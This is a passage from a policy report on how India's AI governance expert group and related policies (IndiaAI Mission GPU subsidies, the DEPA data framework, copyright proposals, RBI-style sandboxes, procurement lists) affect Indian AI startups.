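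But the maker of the fake doctor would never sign a voluntary code, and neither would a service that customers choose because it asks no questions. Voluntary rules mostly influence companies that have a reputation to protect. They work better for problems such as poor documentation by well-meaning companies than for fraud.

The government could choose more than one of these. Nadkarni noted in July that the new law might be part of an overhaul of the Information Technology Act that has been in preparation for some time. Liability for AI-generated content is probably the best place to start, because the Guidelines identified the issue in 2025, courts keep hearing related cases, and a fairly short amendment could settle it. Duties for developers of the most advanced models are harder to write, and India would have to enforce them against companies whose offices, engineers and computers are mostly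 in the United States and China.

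## What the group means for Indian AI startups

The AIGEG has not given any Indian AI startup a new legal duty. MeitY's founding memorandum does not mention startups, and it imposes no registration, fee, licence or test on companies. The group could still affect startups through other bodies that act on its advice. These bodies decide who gets public money and cheap computing, what data a company can train on, which trials it can run under relaxed rules, and what government departments buy.

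Officials have announced or hinted at much more than they have put into effect:

| Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In force | General laws, labelling rules for AI-generated content, subsidised chips |
| Coming into force in stages | The data protection Act, fully from May 2027 |
| Published as a handbook | DEPA, the framework for sharing training data |
| Announced by the minister | A list of approved bidders for government AI projects, help with buying more chips |
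| Expected by unnamed officials | Funding for a few chosen uses, AI sandboxes, a single legal framework |
| Promised but late | The consultation paper on an AI law |

The laws in the first two rows already affect small companies. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) describes the data security and synthetic content duties of firms that use AI. A five-person company that puts a foreign chatbot on its website is still responsible for the customer data it collects.

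### Funding for a few uses

In April, unnamed officials told Aryan that most AI funding would go to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education, with results within 12 to 18 months. Similar accounts in The Mainstream's *Govt moves toward legal framework for regulating AI companies and tech oversight* and EnterpriseAM seem to retell the same report, and no other basis for the claim is known. No list of chosen uses or application process has been found. The money would have to come from programmes such as MeitY's IndiaAI Mission.

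The deadline could matter as much as the choice of sectors. A crop-disease app can show results after one or two harvests, and a maths-tutoring app after a school year. A cancer-screening company can count scans and referrals within 18 months, but it needs years to show that its product saves lives. It may also spend the first few months getting approval from hospital ethics committees. The deadline therefore favours products that are nearly finished and gives companies a reason to measure the results that are quickest to count.

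### Cheap chips and supported models

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees (10,372 crore) over five years. *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026) still gave that figure in October. Startups and researchers can use the Mission's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, for about 65 rupees an hour, according to the opinion article *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

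By August the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The average project gets about 39,000 hours, which is enough to run 55 chips for a month and would cost it about 2.6 million rupees. The total seems to leave out some of the largest awards. In 2025 the government allotted 4,096 chips for six months to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru startup, which comes to about 18 million hours.

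The government has also chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Twelve are for large models and eight for small ones. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists two models from Sarvam, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a family of multilingual models from BharatGen.

Nasscom (2025) counted more than 890 generative AI startups in India, over 83% of them focused on applications. A company that makes software for dentists, for example, will probably never train a large model. It needs data, customers and a cheap way to run someone else's model.

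Sahdev argues that the Mission spends too much on chips, which take over 40% of its budget by one analyst's estimate. He says computing gets cheaper every year without Indian subsidies and a chip bought today will be nearly worthless within about eight years, whereas India's many languages give it data that other countries lack. He is probably right that the market will not supply enough data in the smaller Indian languages. But falling prices in the long run do not help a startup that runs out of money next year. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reports that Indian AI companies are getting funding but struggling to get chips, memory and power.

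The government is responding by adding capacity. According to Aryan, Vaishnaw announced in October that the government would guarantee the use of GPUs for up to five years, presumably so that companies buying chips can count on having customers. It had also floated proposals for another 10,000 GPUs, which would expand the Mission's existing pool by about a quarter. Business Standard reports that the companies supplying the Mission's chips may also offer capacity to global firms. That would help them pay for the equipment, but Indian startups could have to compete with richer foreign customers unless the contracts reserve chips for the startups.

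Subsidised computing can also come with conditions. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government may receive 1–2% of the company in return for subsidised chips, through instruments that convert into equity. At Sarvam's reported $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Taxpayers would gain if Sarvam succeeded. But the government would own part of one AI company while writing rules for its competitors, so the AIGEG should probably disclose any such holding when it recommends where public money should go.

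Sarvam has since announced a service for running open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several Chinese ones. Some people questioned whether a company with preferential access to chips should build a business on foreign models. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call such questions legitimate but attribute Sarvam's decision to government policy. They argue that India has backed selected champions without developing the wider industry those champions need. A startup making medical or legal software might welcome Sarvam's service regardless of its effect on India's technological independence.

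### Training on other people's data

In *India's DEPA Framework*, Abrar (2026) explains that the DEPA data-sharing system is meant to let startups, researchers and larger companies train models on data from hospitals, banks and public agencies. MeitY launched a handbook for the system on 31 October with support from iSPIRT. Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026) says the system combines contracts, controlled computing and privacy safeguards.

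Makhana Mornings' *MeitY launches handbook for controlled AI training* (2026) breaks such a project into decisions about what data the partners may use, where the training runs and what each of them receives. Suppose a startup wants to train a tuberculosis detector on chest X-rays from three hospitals:

1. The hospitals sign a contract that allows the startup to use the X-rays for tuberculosis detection for six months, and for nothing else.
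2. The startup sends its training software to a secure computing environment that holds the images. Its engineers never download them.
3. The software trains the model there. It may add small random changes to the calculations, a technique called differential privacy, so that the finished model reveals very little about any one patient.
4. The startup takes away the trained model, the X-rays stay behind, and the system keeps a record of what data went into the training.

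The random changes reduce accuracy most where there are few examples. A detector for tuberculosis, which is common, might lose little accuracy, but one for a rare lung disease could become useless.

DEPA could save a startup months of negotiation over privacy, but a handbook cannot compel a hospital to share its records. A hospital chain might prefer to sell access to one large company or build its own detector. This is one reason to be sceptical of the $500 billion in value by 2030 mentioned in Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). The article called the framework a draft the day before the launch.

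A startup can also look for data on AIKosh, the government's shared library. The IndiaAI Mission held a workshop in August on how to strengthen it, according to India Education Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026). Somebody still has to clean and label the records, and the Economic Survey noted that Indian startups specialising in this work had yet to emerge at scale, as Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2025-26 Proposes Creation of AI Economic Council* reports. If DEPA is widely adopted, cleaning and labelling data could be a good business to start.

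Personal data from the open internet raises a different problem. The data protection Act exempts data that people publish about themselves, but a developer who collects millions of web pages can rarely tell whether the person in a photograph posted it. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry body, has complained that a clause of the Act could affect AI training, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. The government can grant some exemptions by notification in the first five years after the Act commences, so it could address part of the problem without going to Parliament.

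### The unfinished work on copyright

India has not settled whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books, news and songs without permission. Section 52 of the Copyright Act lists exceptions, including fair dealing for private or personal use such as research. A startup that sells its model would have trouble showing that the training was private or personal use. Naidu (2026), in *Can AI Companies Rely On Section 52 Of Copyright Act*, treats how the section applies to language models as the next big copyright question in India.

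In December 2025, the commerce ministry's committee on AI and copyright proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Authors and publishers could not refuse, but a central body would collect royalties for them once a developer earned money from its model. Nasscom dissented and wanted a copyright exception that would let developers train without paying.

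The proposal would spare a small company negotiations with thousands of publishers that it could not manage itself, and the company would owe nothing until it had revenue. After that, the royalty could still take a large share of its profit. If a startup keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a royalty of 2% of revenue would take a fifth of that profit.

The committee had promised a second paper by February 2026. It had still not prepared one in early October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). The AIGEG could press for a decision through Prasada, who also serves in the commerce ministry. Until the government decides, cautious startups will avoid copyrighted material or pay for it, while bolder competitors take the legal risk of using it without paying.

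### How a regulatory sandbox works

The officials who spoke to Aryan in April also expected "regulatory sandboxes", though it is not entirely clear what they meant. According to the article, AI products "must not overstep" the sandboxes, which sounds more like a permanent limit than a trial. The term has a more definite meaning in Indian finance, where the RBI has run a sandbox since 2019. The RBI relaxes some of its rules while companies in the sandbox test products on real customers.

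Suppose a startup has built a system that lets people approve small payments by speaking in Maithili. It would go through these stages:

1. **Entry.** The startup applies to a group of trials on a set theme, or at any time if the RBI has already closed a round on that theme. It needs a net worth of at least 1 million rupees and a product that is ready to test.
2. **Test design.** The RBI and the startup agree on the number of customers, the largest payment allowed, and what would count as success or failure.
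3. **Assessment.** The RBI decides which rules to relax. It can be flexible about a company's track record or financial strength, for example, but not about customer privacy, identity checks or the security of payments.
4. **Testing.** Customers use the system, usually for about three months, while the RBI watches the results. It can stop the trial early if the system approves payments for the wrong people.
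5. **Evaluation and exit.** The RBI judges whether the product worked. The relaxed rules then expire, and the startup has to settle any remaining obligations to its customers.

The whole process takes about nine months. A company that passes does not automatically get a licence. It still has to meet the normal rules, or persuade the RBI to change them, before it can sell the product widely.

The startup gets evidence it can show banks and investors, and the regulator learns about a product before millions of people use it. But few companies take part. For the first round, on retail payments, 32 companies applied and the RBI chose six. A startup with eight months of cash left may also be unable to afford a nine-month trial.

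The AIGEG could not run a sandbox like this by itself, because it has no rules to relax, but it could ask several regulators to run one together. India's financial regulators already share a sandbox for products that more than one of them regulates. A company applies once, and the regulator responsible for the product's main feature takes the lead. The Maithili system might also need the telecommunications department if it worked over ordinary phone calls, and a shared AI sandbox could include both.

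### Selling to the government

Vaishnaw's plans in October included a list of approved startups and other companies that could bid for AI projects in central and state departments, Aryan reports. A startup could then prove once that its system is safe, rather than to every department separately. This might be worth more than a grant to a company that makes software for government schools.

Whether small companies benefit will depend on the entry requirements. If the government asks for three years of profits or ten earlier contracts, the list will be mostly large IT firms. Indian procurement rules already let departments waive turnover and experience requirements for recognised startups, and the government could do the same here.

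### Two startups compared

Two hypothetical companies have 20 employees each. One makes software that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, and the other makes a voice system that answers customer calls.

| | Eye-disease startup | Call-centre startup |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Possible, since health is one of the favoured fields | Unlikely |
| Training data | Hospital images, perhaps through DEPA | Call recordings from its clients |
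| Main customers | Public and private hospitals | Banks, telecom companies and online shops |
| Main rules today | Medical device licensing, data protection | Data protection, and the rules its clients have to follow |
| Likely readiness category | Deploy or pilot | Pilot or defer, if it replaces staff |

The eye-disease startup has more to gain from the group. It works in a favoured field, it could use subsidised chips, and its software displaces few workers because it helps in places with too few eye doctors. But it depends more on the government. If the health programme left out eye disease, or if the 18 months ran out before the startup got its licence, it could lose both its grant and its largest potential customer.

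The call-centre startup can sell its system without the group's approval. Companies in India are increasingly using language models for customer support, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). A private bank could buy the system even if the group had deferred it, so the startup would mainly lose the chance of government contracts. Some private customers might also hesitate, since a bank may not want to be seen replacing staff with a product that the government thinks should wait.

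The finance ministry's economists had this kind of company in mind when they warned that "unchecked replacement of the workforce by automation has destabilising effects". A version of its product that only suggests answers to staff would probably get a better classification, although the bank could still use it to hire fewer people.

### What small companies want from the group

Few individual founders appear to have commented publicly on the AIGEG. The most detailed view from small companies is a July 2026 letter to Vaishnaw and Prasada from the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology developers in India and abroad. The association strongly supports one central body for AI policy. A startup that sells to hospitals and insurers now has to follow rules from several authorities, and would benefit if someone made them consistent.

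The association mainly wants predictability. It has asked the group to publish the evidence behind its classification of AI uses, review the results regularly and set clear criteria for moving from a pilot to wider use. Without such criteria, a startup could run a successful pilot and still not know whether it would be allowed to expand, which would make investors reluctant to fund it.

It also warned that sandboxes can exclude small companies through their entry criteria, timelines and reporting duties. Compliance in general can exclude them too, because much of the cost is fixed. If a new rule requires every AI company to employ a compliance officer for 3 million rupees a year, a startup with revenue of 30 million rupees spends 10% of its revenue on the officer, while a company with revenue of 30 billion spends 0.01%. The association therefore asked for guidance that a team without compliance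 staff can follow, and for Indian rules that match international standards, so that developers do not have to build a separate product for each country.

The association wants liability to fall on whoever can best reduce a risk. An application developer often can't see how the underlying model was trained, and the company that trained it can't see every use. The principle is sensible and similar to the graded liability in the Guidelines. But an injured customer would have to work out which company was in control, unless the law also specifies whom to sue first.

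The association's letter asks the group to recognise that competition is already vigorous at every level of the AI industry, including cloud computing and foundation models. That view would suit a large technology company, and Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of the association's funding. A startup that depends on two or three foreign suppliers for its model might disagree.

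Startups took part in Nasscom's June meeting with the UN human rights office on audits, benchmarks, impact assessments and ways for users to complain. These tools could help a small company win a cautious customer such as a hospital, but each one takes time and money. Nasscom argued that rules have to be workable where resources are limited.

The arrangement arguably favours companies that already have influence. Startups have no seat of their own on either body and must rely mainly on Nasscom, which also represents the large IT firms they compete with. A large firm can send someone to every consultation in Delhi, while a founder in Indore may hear of a new rule from a customer. Concentrating money on a few uses could make this worse, because companies that know the officials are better placed to argue that their products qualify.

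There is also a good argument for narrow funding. The government has limited money, and spreading it over hundreds of startups might leave each with too little to finish anything. The government could reduce the risk of favouritism by choosing which problems to fund instead of which companies. For example, it could offer to pay for any system that detects eye disease to an agreed standard, have the entries tested independently and publish the results.

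Startups may be able to take part in the group's work, since the memorandum requires it to work with "industry and other stakeholders" on the ten-year roadmap. The group could invite written comments from any company and hold some meetings online, both at little cost. It could also ask the small developers among Nasscom's members to choose their own representative for those discussions.
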